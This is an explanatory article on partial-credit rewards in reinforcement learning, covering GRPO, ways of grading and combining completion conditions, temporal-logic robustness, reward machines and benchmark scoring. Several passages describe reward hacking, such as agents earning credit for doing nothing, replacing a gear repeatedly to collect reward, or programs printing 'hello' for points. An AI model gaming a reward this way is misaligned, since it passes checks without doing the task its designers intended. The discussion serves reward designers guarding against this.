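# Partial-credit rewards: turning completion conditions into graded scores, and what agents learn from them

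## Agents, goals and the problem of rare success

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, improves by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores what happened, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Engineers use the method to train game players, robot controllers and, in recent years, language models that solve mathematics problems or write software. Many of these tasks have a completion condition, a test that is true exactly when the whole task is done. A designer can reward the agent only for meeting that condition, but if success is rare, the agent may go through thousands of attempts without receiving anything it can learn from. Designers therefore often add partial credit, which is reward for meeting part of the completion condition. Partial credit may speed up learning, but it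 may also produce an agent that becomes very good at parts of tasks without learning to complete them.

### Learning from reward

Suppose a robot must put five dishes on a shelf. At each moment, the robot and its surroundings are in some *state*, which includes the positions of the arm and the dishes. The robot takes an *action*, such as closing its gripper. The state then changes, and the robot receives a *reward*, a single number that is very often zero. One attempt from start to finish is an *episode*. Training changes the robot's *policy*, which is its rule for choosing actions. The policy is usually a neural network that takes in the state and gives each possible action a probability.

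Training aims to raise the *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode. Later rewards usually count for less, by a factor γ (gamma) per step:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 received 100 steps ahead adds only about 0.37 to the return. The return therefore depends on when a reward arrives as well as on its size, so discounting favours quick success over slow success.

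Several families of algorithm raise the return. The family behind most language-model training is the policy gradient, and its simplest member, as Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, sets it out, has three steps. Run the current policy for a whole episode and record every state, action and reward. For each action, add up the discounted rewards that came after it. Then shift the network's parameters θ a little:

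θ ← θ + α Σₜ (Gₜ − b) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave the action taken at step t, and ∇ log π is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. Gₜ is the return from step t onwards, b is a baseline such as the average return, and α is a small step size. The update makes an action more likely if the return that followed it was above b, and less likely if it was below.

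The rule doesn't identify which actions caused a success. If the robot happened to wave its arm before shelving the last dish, the update strengthens the waving too, and this effect averages out only over many episodes, some of which succeed without the waving. If every episode has a return of zero, the average is also zero, so the bracketed term is zero and learning stops because θ doesn't change.

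A language model fits the same scheme. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and a whole answer is an episode. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group-relative training, or GRPO, which is now the dominant method. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and a scorer gives each a reward. Each answer's *advantage*, which replaces Gₜ − b above, is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The baseline is therefore the model's current average on that prompt. The Chinese company DeepSeek used GRPO to train its R1-Zero model, sampling 16 answers per question and checking the final answers by fixed rules. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model's accuracy on a well-known mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

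### Sparse and dense reward

"Dish 1 is on the shelf" is a *predicate*, a function that checks whether a condition holds in a state or a history. The completion condition for the robot's task is the conjunction of five of them:

done = on-shelf(dish 1) AND on-shelf(dish 2) AND … AND on-shelf(dish 5)

A reward of 1 when this is true and 0 otherwise is a *sparse reward*. Four dishes on the shelf and one on the floor earn the same as five on the floor. The obvious alternative pays 0.2 for each dish on the shelf at the end, so that three dishes earn 0.6. That is a *dense reward*, meaning one that varies often enough to tell better attempts from worse ones before any attempt succeeds. (A designer could go further and grade each predicate, for instance by how close a dish is to the shelf.)

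*Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the same pair of rewards for an agent whose software must pass M automatic tests. The dense reward is the fraction of tests that pass, and the sparse reward is 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise.

A dense reward in this sense can still arrive only once, at the end. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) describes agent training in which language-model judges compare each finished report with criteria that people wrote, and the reward is the fraction of criteria the report meets. The model writes eight reports per question, and training compares each report's reward with the group's mean. *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives the reward only when the attempt is over, using a weighted sum of criteria, mainly task completion but also others such as style.

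The timing of the reward matters because sparse reward causes two difficulties, which *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) distinguishes. Before the first success, all failed attempts have the same return, so nothing guides the search. After a success, the algorithm must work out which of the many steps led to it. A fractional score given at the end eases the first difficulty but does much less for the second. Rewarding the robot as each dish lands on the shelf helps with both.

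### The arithmetic of rare success

A task that requires many conditions at once is hard to complete by luck. If a task has ten conditions and an untrained policy meets each one independently half the time, it meets all ten with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or once in 1,024 attempts on average. Even after 1,024 attempts, there is a 37% chance that none has succeeded. In group-relative training with groups of eight, (1023/1024)⁸, or about 99.2%, of groups contain no success. Every advantage in such a group is zero, so the computing time used on it is wasted. If the designer instead scores attempts by the fraction of conditions met, all eight scores are equal in only about one group in 50,000.

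Early improvement barely shows under the sparse reward either:

| Chance of meeting each of ten conditions (also the average fraction met) | Full success | Groups of eight with no success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 1,024 | 99.2% |
| 0.6 | 1 in 165 | 95.3% |
| 0.7 | 1 in 35 | 79.5% |
| 0.8 | 1 in 9 | 40.3% |
| 0.9 | 1 in 3 | 3.2% |

A policy that has improved from 0.5 to 0.6 on every condition has made real progress, but 95% of its groups still contain only failures. By the time sparse reward becomes informative, the agent has already learned most of the task, so it must have learned from some other signal.

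The figure of 1 in 1,024 is an illustration, not an estimate for any particular robot. It assumes that the conditions are independent, but in real tasks they tend to be met together, since a robot that can grip one dish can probably grip the next. Full success is therefore more common than multiplying the probabilities suggests. It is also less rare in the five-dish task than in the ten-condition one: at even odds per dish, the robot succeeds once in 32 attempts, and 78% of groups of eight attempts have no success.

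The effect does appear in training logs, however. In the first experiments of *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026), a question-answering model earned its task reward only if its answer matched the reference exactly. That reward was 0.0 at all of the several hundred training steps, and the model collected only a small reward for correct formatting. Once the experimenters switched to scoring the word overlap between answer and reference, the average task reward was 0.23 by the fifth step, and rewards varied enough within groups for the model to learn from them.

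Groups in which every attempt succeeds are uninformative for the same reason. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that with k right answers out of R and a right-or-wrong reward, the advantages before any division are 1 − k/R for a right answer and −k/R for a wrong one. Two right answers in eight give +0.75 and −0.25, while none or eight give zero for every answer. Adding another term to the reward can make the all-success groups informative. In *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026), a group of eight successes can still produce an update because the attempts differ in length or in how they ended, but a group of eight failures produces none.

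Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, counted how often this happens in 800 groups of four answers, logged while training a nine-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic problems. Every answer was wrong in 54.75% of the groups and right in 14.5%, so 69% of the groups contributed nothing. The average success rate would predict fewer such groups because it doesn't reflect how much success varies between problems. In a measurement with pairs of answers, the model never solved 57.5% of the problems and always solved 22.5%. Its mean success rate of about a third predicts that 56% of pairs will tie, but 90% did. Nie and colleagues prove that such variation can only raise the share of useless groups.

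### Remedies that leave the reward alone

All-or-nothing reward can work, and much of its apparent weakness in the same experiments came from how the algorithm used it. With a right-or-wrong reward throughout, standard group-relative training with groups of four raised accuracy from 25.5% to only 28.4%, but doubling the group size raised it to 81.7%. Accuracy also reached 73.8% with groups of four when each answer was compared with a fixed score of one half, so that a right answer always counted +1 and a wrong one −1.

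Pu and colleagues press this point hardest. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of n contains both successes and failures with probability

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the model solves a task 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 34% with eight attempts and 81% with 32. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday chores in simulated phone and computer applications, using large groups of attempts, the sparse reward and some measures to keep training stable. The model's score rose by more than 50 points and reached the top of the public leaderboard in February 2026. They argue that partial credit may reward progress along a route that never leads to success, and that it is unnecessary with enough attempts.

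The number of attempts needed depends heavily on p. When p is 1 in 1,024, their sizing formula gives roughly 1,650 attempts per task for an 80% chance of a useful group. Running that many is hard when each attempt is a long session with real software, and harder still with a physical robot. Sampling more seems a good solution when the starting policy succeeds a few per cent of the time. When it practically never succeeds, the designer needs another source of information, and partial credit is one of the easiest to provide.

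### One number, two purposes

Training maximises the return, so the reward defines the agent's goal as well as guiding its learning. This makes partial credit controversial. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, observes that standard practice uses a single reward function both to evaluate the agent and to guide it, and gives chess as an example. A reward for winning alone expresses what the designer wants but is very sparse. Adding a reward for taking the opponent's queen gives the agent more to learn from, but capturing queens is not the designer's goal.

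Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, describe the same dual role in *shaping rewards*, which designers add to a task's own reward to guide learning. They cite the standard textbook's advice that a reward should express what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. They also note that practitioners seldom follow this advice and that one of the textbook's own examples departs from it.

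One reward may not be suited to both training an agent and judging it. A robot that reliably shelves four of the five dishes but never all five collects 0.8 per attempt, whether it is still on the way to five or has stopped improving. A training reward that differs from what the designer wants is called a *proxy reward*, and an agent can sometimes score well on it through behaviour nobody wanted, which is known as reward hacking. Sorg proposes keeping the designer's reward for judging the agent and training it on a second reward, chosen purely by how well the resulting agent scores on the first. He finds that this can help when the agent is limited in its ability to maximise the designer's reward, as is every agent that fails to learn from sparse reward. He also provides an algorithm that improves the second reward step by step while the agent is running. In several test environments, it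 produced better agents than training directly on the designer's reward.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A theorem can establish whether a given form of partial credit changes which policy is best in any task that meets its assumptions. But a finite training run may not reach the best policy, so theorems about learning speed have to be proved separately.

Controlled experiments train the same agent on the same task under different rewards. They are informative only if the experimenter judges the trained agents by the completion condition, because an agent trained with partial credit will look better on a scale that awards partial credit. The results can also depend heavily on other training choices. In Nie and colleagues' setting, anyone who had tested sparse reward only with groups of four and the standard comparison with the group's mean would have dismissed it.

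Reports of agents that exploited an intermediate reward show that this can happen, and often how. They don't show how common it is, because people write up striking failures but rarely uneventful successes.

Surveys and user studies instead examine the people who write rewards. Booth and colleagues, for instance, paired computer experiments with a study in which 30 experienced practitioners designed rewards for a small grid-world task. Such studies can show which mistakes competent people make when the task is simple enough for a researcher to check the answer. It is harder to know whether they make the same mistakes on larger tasks, where they have colleagues and months of testing.

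## How a completion condition becomes a score between zero and one

Giving 0.2 for each of the five dishes on the shelf involves three design choices. Each dish earns all of its credit or none, the five scores are added with equal weight, and only the final arrangement counts, regardless of what happened on the way. Each choice has alternatives. Nearly all of them give a finished task full marks, but they can rank unfinished attempts quite differently.

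### Grading one condition

A *graded predicate* returns a number from 0 to 1 instead of true or false. Counts are the easiest conditions to grade. If an agent must collect N logs and has n, then

grade = min(1, n/N)

If a task requires ten logs, an agent with seven scores 0.7. The score is capped at 1, so an eleventh log adds nothing. Neural MMO 2.0 (2023), a simulated game world for training many agents at once, builds its tasks from predicates like this, which return progress as a number from 0 to 1.

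Distances need one more decision. BEHAVIOR, a Stanford benchmark of 1,000 simulated household activities for robots, includes a reward that doesn't grade distance at all: BEHAVIOR's *reaching_goal_reward* pays 10 when the robot's hand is within 0.1 m of its target and 0 otherwise, so 0.11 m and 3 m earn the same. To grade the same condition, a designer must choose a distance D at which credit begins:

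grade = max(0, min(1, (D − d)/(D − 0.1)))

With D at 1.1 m, a hand 0.6 m away earns 0.5. Beyond 1.1 m the grade stays at zero, so an agent whose attempts all end farther away than that has no more to learn from than under a sparse reward. A much larger D removes this flat region but makes the slope shallower. With D at 10.1 m, moving half a metre closer adds only 0.05.

Straight-line distance can also be the wrong measure. A dish 5 cm below the shelf board is close to its place, but the robot has to move it away first, out and around the edge, to get it there. One remedy is a gate, a second condition that must hold before the grade counts. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a simulated task in which a robot plugs in a USB-C cable. The score is the insertion depth divided by the required 10.4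 mm, but it stays at zero while the plug is more than 8.8 mm off to the side.

Even with the gate, this score leaves out part of the completion condition, which also requires the plug to be stationary and the robot to have let go and moved its gripper more than 4 cm away. A plug that is fully in the socket but still in the gripper therefore scores 1, even though the task is unfinished.

### Combining the grades

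Suppose a task has three conditions, and the designer must combine an attempt's grades of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 into one score. Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, list three common ways to extend "and" from true and false to values between 0 and 1: the minimum, the product and the Łukasiewicz conjunction, which for two grades is max(0, a + b − 1). For more grades, the Łukasiewicz rule adds up how far each grade falls below 1 and subtracts the total from 1, with a floor of 0. Here the shortfalls are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, so the score is 0.2. The other common choices are the mean and the weighted sum.

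| Rule | Score | Gain if the 0.5 rises to 0.6 | Gain if the 0.9 rises to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.73 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Weighted sum (weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Product | 0.36 | 0.072 | 0.04 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The mean rises when any condition improves, which makes it the easiest of these scores to learn from early on. But a high grade on one condition can make up for a low grade on another. Grades of 1, 1 and 0.2 have the same mean as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, so you can't tell from the score that one condition has nearly failed. A weighted sum has the same problem, though the designer's weights determine how much a gain in one condition offsets a loss in another. With the weights in the table, the agent gains most by perfecting the condition it already does best.

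Taking the minimum makes the score equal to the lowest grade, so high grades on other conditions can't compensate for it. Grades of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give the same score as 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The agent can therefore raise its score only by improving its weakest condition. This is a problem if the agent can't yet affect that condition, because progress on the others leaves the score unchanged.

The product is a compromise between the two. If no grade is zero, raising any grade raises the score, and raising the lowest grade by a given amount raises it most. A single zero makes the whole score zero. The product also shrinks quickly as conditions are added, so ten grades of 0.5 multiply to about 0.001. The small size of these scores matters less in group-relative training, which divides by the group's standard deviation, so a spread between 0.001 and 0.002 counts for about as much as one between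 0.1 and 0.2.

The Łukasiewicz conjunction is in one sense the strictest rule, but it still lets a high grade on one condition make up for a low grade on another. When the score is above zero, it depends only on the sum of the grades, so the rule ranks those attempts exactly as the mean does. Unlike the mean, though, with ten conditions it gives no credit unless the average grade exceeds 0.9, which brings back most of the difficulty that partial credit was supposed to remove.

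The three versions of "and" can also be read as probabilities of full success. If 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 are the rates at which a policy meets each condition over many attempts, the minimum, 50%, is the highest possible rate of meeting all three together, which occurs when the failures overlap as much as possible. The Łukasiewicz conjunction, 20%, is the lowest possible rate, which occurs when the failures never overlap. The product, 36%, is the rate when the failures are independent.

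If each condition is simply true or false rather than graded, the minimum, the product and the Łukasiewicz conjunction all reduce to the sparse reward. Hugging Face's *Reward Functions*, the documentation for a simulation toolkit, describes an "and" with a similar effect. It triggers only when both of the rewards beneath it are positive, so an agent that earns just one gets nothing from the combination. To give partial credit with true-or-false conditions, a designer has to average or count them.

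### Counting true conditions in BEHAVIOR

BEHAVIOR's designers chose to count. Each activity comes with a list of goal predicates, such as a particular candle being on top of a particular table, and according to BEHAVIOR's *predicate_goal* the episode ends once all of them hold. The code for BEHAVIOR's tasks also computes the share of goal conditions that currently hold and stores it with a minus sign as the *potential*, a number attached to the current state. BEHAVIOR's *potential_reward* then pays the drop in potential from one step to the next, with no discount factor. If a goal has five conditions, meeting one pays 0.2 and undoing it costs 0.2. (Whether to pay the level of a score or its change makes a large difference to what the agent learns, which the theory of shaping rewards addresses.)

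The benchmark's annual challenge ranks robots by a similar share, but some of its activities can end in more than one acceptable arrangement. The 2025 contest used the share of sub-goals met in the best-matching arrangement. In terms of the combination rules, this takes the mean within each arrangement and then the maximum across arrangements. If a robot has met three of four conditions for one arrangement and one of two for another, it scores 0.75, and progress on the second raises the score only once its share exceeds 0.75.

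BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard* describes this score as a smoother and more reliable way to compare policies than the success rate. The provisional results partly support this, but they also show that the two measures can disagree. On the public validation tasks, the team with the highest partial-credit score, 0.26, fully completed 11.2% of tasks, while the next three teams scored between 0.17 and 0.19 but fully completed between 12.8% and 14.4%. On the held-out test, the same team led on both measures, by about one percentage point on each. Partial credit also did little to separate the weakest entries. Of the five teams that completed no tasks, four scored zero on partial credit and the fifth scored 0.0019.

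The organisers still use partial credit as the main measure. BEHAVIOR's *Evaluation and Rules* for 2026 bases the ranking on the share of goal predicates that hold at the end of each episode, averaged over 100 tasks.

### Scoring a whole attempt with temporal logic

Some conditions concern an entire attempt and not just its last moment, such as never knocking over a lamp. *Temporal logic* is a formal language for these. It adds words like "always" and "eventually" to the usual "and", "or" and "not". Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, wrote robots' tasks as formulas in such a language and used each formula's *robustness* as the reward. Robustness is a number for how comfortably an attempt satisfies the formula, or how badly it fails. The rules build it up from the parts:

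- A basic condition, such as "distance below 0.2 m", has a robustness of 0.2 minus the distance at that moment.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the minimum of its parts, and "or" takes the maximum.
- "Always" takes the minimum over the moments from now to the end, and "eventually" takes the maximum.

A positive result means that the attempt satisfies the formula, and a negative one means that it doesn't.

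Take a gripper that must at some point come within 0.2 m of the shelf and must always stay more than 0.1 m from a lamp. Here is an attempt with four moments, all in metres:

| Moment | Distance to shelf | 0.2 − distance | Distance to lamp | Distance − 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

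"Eventually near the shelf" takes the largest number in the third column, 0.1. "Always clear of the lamp" takes the smallest in the last column, 0.05. The "and" takes the smaller of the two, so the robustness is 0.05. The attempt succeeds, and its narrowest pass by the lamp determines the score.

One of Li and colleagues' test tasks has a stricter form, in which the gripper must eventually reach its goal and then stay there, so an "always" goes inside the "eventually". For each moment, the rule takes the worst value from then to the end, which gives −0.6, −0.3, −0.1 and −0.1, and then takes the best of these. The result is −0.1 because the gripper reached the shelf at moment 2 but then drifted away.

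This method appeals to designers because the reward follows mechanically from a statement of the task. Its weaknesses come from taking the minimum. One condition at one moment sets the whole score, so the agent would have scored no higher by staying much farther from the lamp at moments 0, 2 and 3. If one condition is in degrees and another in metres, a 0.3 m error in position will not affect the score when there is also a 20-degree error in tilt, unless the designer rescales them.

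"Always" is especially harsh when the underlying condition is either true or false, because a single lapse scores the same as permanent failure. Tabuada and Neider instead give "always" five grades for a system that runs forever: the condition holds at every moment, fails only finitely often, both holds and fails infinitely often, holds only finitely often, or never holds. The designer doesn't have to supply any numbers. These grades don't carry over directly to episodes that end. The nearest equivalent there is the share of moments at which the condition holds, which lets good moments compensate for bad ones.

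### Fitting robustness into the unit interval

Robustness has no fixed range. It comes in whatever units the conditions use, and it can be negative. A designer who wants a score between 0 and 1 can pick a shortfall L that earns nothing and use

grade = max(0, min(1, 1 + robustness/L))

With L = 0.5, a robustness of −0.1 becomes 0.8, and any robustness of zero or more becomes 1. Every successful attempt therefore gets the same score. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−k × robustness)) instead gives comfortable successes higher scores than narrow ones. With k = 10, it turns −0.1 into 0.27 and 0.05 into 0.62. However, the boundary between failure and success is now 0.5, and no attempt scores a full 1.

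Neither function puts a worse attempt above a better one. But training maximises an average over many attempts, and averages can change order. Compare a careful policy that always succeeds with a robustness of 0.05 and a reckless one that reaches 0.5 in half of its attempts and −0.1 in the rest:

| Score | Careful policy (always succeeds) | Reckless policy (succeeds half the time) |
|---|---|---|
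| Raw robustness | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Capped at 1, with L = 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Logistic, with k = 10 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Only the capped score prefers the policy that always completes the task. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) make the general objection in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* that maximising average robustness can favour a policy that does very well on a few attempts but often violates the specification. They instead maximise the probability of satisfying the specification. To keep some preference for safe margins, they assume small random disturbances in the observations and treat each basic condition as holding with some probability. This also turns a margin into a number between 0 and 1, with the advantage that the number can be read as a probability.

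### Order, undoing and what was true at the start

Counting completed parts sounds simple, but an attempt can go back on itself. Suppose the robot's plan is to shelve dishes 1 to 5 in order. It shelves dish 1, skips dish 2, and shelves dishes 3 and 4. It then knocks dish 1 to the floor, shelves dish 5 and finally knocks off dish 4. Dishes 3 and 5 remain on the shelf. Four reasonable rules give four different scores:

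| Counting rule | Dishes counted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Every dish shelved at any time | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 0.8 |
| Most dishes on the shelf at once | 1, 3, 4 (or 3, 4, 5) | 0.6 |
| Dishes on the shelf at the end | 3, 5 | 0.4 |
| Planned steps done before the first gap | 1 | 0.2 |

Current robot benchmarks differ on when in an episode they measure the score. *Train Together or Merge Later?* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports the peak, the largest share of goal predicates that hold at the same moment during the episode. BEHAVIOR's 2026 rule uses the end state. Scoring the peak gives credit to a robot that nearly finished before an accident, which helps diagnose what the robot can do. The peak would be riskier as a training reward, because nothing that happens after it can lower the score.

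*PAIR* (Pyo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports both an any-order count and progress to the first gap for robots in a simulated smart home. The robot control model π0.5, fine-tuned on human demonstrations, completed none of the 120 test episodes. It completed 14.7% of all subtasks when counted in any order, but on average only 8.9% of an episode's plan before the first subtask it failed. Part of the difference may arise because the first figure pools all 1,079 subtasks, which gives long plans more weight, while the second averages over episodes.

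The breakdown by skill is more informative than either total. The model completed 38% of navigation subtasks, 12.6% of pick-ups and no placements. By these figures, about four-fifths of the subtasks it completed consisted of driving to the right spot. An unweighted count therefore gives a score of about one-seventh to a robot that can mostly just navigate. Progress to the first gap gives a lower score, but it ignores everything the robot does correctly after one mistake, and it makes sense only if the steps must happen in that order.

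Conditions that already hold at the start cause a different distortion. If two of the five dishes begin on the shelf, a plain share starts at 0.4 and a robot can collect that by standing still. Pyo and colleagues deal with this by leaving such steps out of an episode's plan, for instance the step of opening a door that is already open. The drawback of leaving a condition out is that the agent loses nothing by spoiling it. A designer can instead subtract the starting share s₀ and rescale:

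score = (s − s₀)/(1 − s₀)

If two of five dishes start on the shelf, adding a third earns 1/3, while knocking off one of the original two instead gives −1/3. BEHAVIOR's training reward has a similar effect because it rewards only changes. The formula for the 2026 challenge divides the number of predicates that hold at the end by the total, without correcting for those that already held at the start.

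### Reward machines

When a score depends on history, the agent may not be able to predict its reward from the current state. In Chen and colleagues' gear-meshing task, for example, the robot must put a gear on its peg and press a start button, after which the gear must turn for a full second with the robot no longer holding it. A snapshot of a turning gear doesn't show how long it has been turning. Such a reward violates standard reinforcement learning's assumption that the current state contains everything relevant to future rewards. Li and colleagues avoid the issue by giving robustness as a reward only once, at the end of the episode, but the algorithm must then determine which moments mattered.

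A *reward machine* solves the problem by adding a small memory. It is an automaton, a diagram of stages with arrows between them, that runs alongside the task. Each arrow has a predicate that triggers it and a reward for following it. For the gear task, the stages could be "gear loose", "gear on peg", "button pressed" and "done", with a clock that times the final second. A designer might set each arrow's reward to 1/3. The policy receives the current stage along with the ordinary state, so the reward again depends only on the policy's input.

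The designer still has to decide what happens when a completed stage is undone. If the gear falls off its peg after the robot has pressed the button, a machine with only forward arrows will keep counting the first stage as complete. A backward arrow fixes that, but the designer then has to choose how much reward to subtract when the machine follows it. If nothing is subtracted, the robot can collect 1/3 repeatedly by removing and replacing the gear.

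Writing such a machine by hand is feasible for four stages but tedious for a long specification. Bozkurt and colleagues derive one automatically from a temporal-logic formula with real-time limits. Previous methods gave the agent a record of its recent states, which becomes unmanageable when a formula covers a long period. The derived automaton can be in several stages at once, because a formula with "and" creates several obligations, each with its own clock reading. The list of active stages and clock readings serves as the agent's memory. They prove that the total reward is at most 1 and that a policy that achieves 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. This guarantee doesn't extend to lower rewards, so a policy that earns 0.9 may still fail in ways the designer cares about.

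### A ladder for computer programs

With computer programs, the order of the stages comes from the task itself, because a program can't print anything before it runs and can't run before it parses. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, built a score on this fact for language models that write solutions to programming-contest problems. In their benchmark runs, the strongest of three models wrote valid Python 83.4% of the time but passed all the tests only 14.3% of the time. Roughly a quarter of failures printed nothing at all, often because the program computed a result and never printed it. A reward for passing tests gives such a program zero, the same as gibberish. The ladder separates them, with k the number of tests passed out of T:

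| Stage reached | Score |
|---|---|
| Doesn't parse | 0 |
| Parses as valid Python | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Prints anything | 0.6 |
| Passes k of T tests | 0.6 + 0.4 × k/T |

This score measures progress to the first gap, using weights chosen by the designer, and those weights are questionable. A program that prints "hello" in response to every problem earns 0.6, and solving the problem adds only 0.4. If there are ten tests, passing each one adds 0.04, a fifth of the credit for valid syntax.

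The full reward dilutes correctness further by adding 0.6 times the ladder score to 0.4 times a security score from Bandit, a tool that scans Python code for risky patterns. Every program in the evaluation had a perfect security score, including those that didn't parse. An unparseable program therefore earns 0.4, the "hello" program 0.76, and a correct and secure one 1. Letting one condition compensate for the other is harmful here, because a program that doesn't parse is useless even if it is secure. Multiplying the two scores would have given it zero.

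The evidence that the ladder helps is thin. Sijwali and Saha tested each model on only 20 problems. Their best trained version produced valid syntax for 60% of problems, up from 45% before reinforcement learning. It also passed at least one test on one problem, which no other version did. Two other trained versions fell to 15% and 25% valid syntax. Sijwali and Saha acknowledge that they ran no comparison with a right-or-wrong reward. Their reported mean rewards are also hard to reconcile with the ladder. A starting model with 45% valid programs should average at least 0.45, but they report 0.40.

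### When the partial scores hardly vary

A graded score helps learning only if attempts receive different grades. Chen and colleagues provide an unusually large check on this. They had language models write and revise robot-control programs, and ran about 28,000 simulated attempts across their experiments. Five of the tasks had a partial-credit score, which the software logged for every attempt.

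| Task | Partial-credit score | What the logs showed |
|---|---|---|
| Hanging a wrench on a hook | Share of three conditions | 80% of episodes at exactly 1/3 |
| Plugging in a USB-C cable | Insertion depth, with a gate | 3% of scores strictly between 0 and 1 |
| Meshing a gear | Whether the one gear turns | Only 0 or 1 possible |
| Dropping two syringes in a box | Share of syringes in the box | Same as the success rate per syringe |
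| Routing a cable | Lower of two shares | Some added detail, in quarters |

The wrench task has three conditions: the hook passes through the wrench's ring, the hook and wrench press against each other with some minimum force, and the wrench is nearly still. A wrench that the robot has never touched is still, which meets one of the three conditions, so the robot scored 1/3 without achieving anything.

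The cable task could also have given credit for doing nothing, but its combination rule prevents this. Four of its conditions concern where the cable lies, and two require that the robot has let go and the cable is at rest. An untouched cable meets only the last two. A mean over all six would have given 1/3 for doing nothing, as with the wrench, but the rule takes the lower of the shares met in each group, which is 0.

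Subtracting the free 1/3 from the wrench score would remove credit the agent didn't earn, but it wouldn't make the score more informative, because the same 80% of episodes would then tie at 0. The score doesn't register any progress between leaving the wrench alone and getting its ring over the hook. A graded predicate for the distance between ring and hook would add some of that detail, and a stage for grasping the wrench might too.

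Chen and colleagues conclude that the partial scores added little to their success measure, and they left the scores out of their reported results. They never trained a policy on the scores by reinforcement learning, so the logs don't show how well one would have learned from them. The lack of intermediate scores may also be partly due to the kind of agent. A finished program often succeeds at a task in every layout or in none, as 84% of the final programs for the USB-C task did. A policy that begins with random movements and improves gradually would probably leave more plugs halfway into the socket, so a score for insertion depth would distinguish more outcomes.

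## What theory says about partial credit that prefers the wrong behaviour

A score can rank every state correctly and still rank policies wrongly. Four dishes on the shelf score more than three, and five score the most. But averaging scores over attempts can put a worse policy ahead of a better one, as it did with the careful and reckless policies. Adding up rewards within an episode can do the same.

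### A high average with no successes

Suppose the robot can follow only two policies. Policy A carries the dishes one at a time and always shelves four of the five before time runs out. Policy B carries all five in a stack. It succeeds 70% of the time, and otherwise drops the stack and shelves nothing. If each dish on the shelf at the end earns 0.2, A averages 0.8 and B averages 0.7, so training favours A, even though it never completes the task.

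An average score generally says little about the success rate. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-Support-Weighted Proposals for Test-Time Verified VLA Policies*, derive bounds for a robot that handles four objects. Each object contributes up to a fifth of the score, and completing the whole task adds the last fifth. A failed attempt therefore scores at most 0.8, as in the dish task, and an average score of S implies only that

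max(0, 5S − 4) ≤ success rate ≤ S

If a task has five equally weighted conditions, an average score of 0.8 is consistent with any success rate from 0% to 80%, and an average of 0.9 with any from 50% to 90%. With 100 such conditions, a policy can average 0.99 without ever completing the task.

In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) found a similar reversal when testing language models on simulated banking work. On the single-turn tasks, Gemini 4 Argon had a higher mean score than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.513 vs. 0.438), but Opus fully completed more of its attempts (42.0% vs. 38.5%). Gemini had 28 partly successful attempts out of 200, with an average score of about 0.91, while Opus had four. The uncertainty intervals overlap widely, so these results don't settle which model is better.

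A bonus for finishing is the obvious remedy. *Terminal-RSI* (2026) describes an audit of 4,352 attempts by agents that work in a computer terminal, in which failed attempts collected 50.09% of the partial-credit reward. The revised reward keeps partial credit below 1 and adds a full point for success, so every failure scores less than every success. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, use a comparable score for agents that run errands in simulated applications: 1 for success, plus half the share of checks that pass at the end. Applied to the dishes, it gives:

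| Policy | Success rate | Average share of dishes | Success plus half the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always four dishes | 0% | 0.80 | 0.400 |
| B: all five 70% of the time, otherwise none | 70% | 0.70 | 1.050 |
| C: all five 25% of the time, otherwise none | 25% | 0.25 | 0.375 |

B now scores well above A. C still ranks below a policy that never succeeds, because a bonus corrects the order of individual attempts but a policy's score averages its successes and failures.

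Ma and colleagues prove that the combined score and the plain success rate have the same best policies if some policy can complete the task with certainty, because only such a policy collects the maximum. The same holds for a reward of 0.2 per dish. If certain success is impossible, training trades some chance of success for more partial completion, at a rate set by the weight on partial credit. Ma and colleagues regard this trade as the purpose of partial credit. Their guarantee also covers only the best policy, so a robot that could learn to shelve five dishes every time may still settle on A if it never finds out how.

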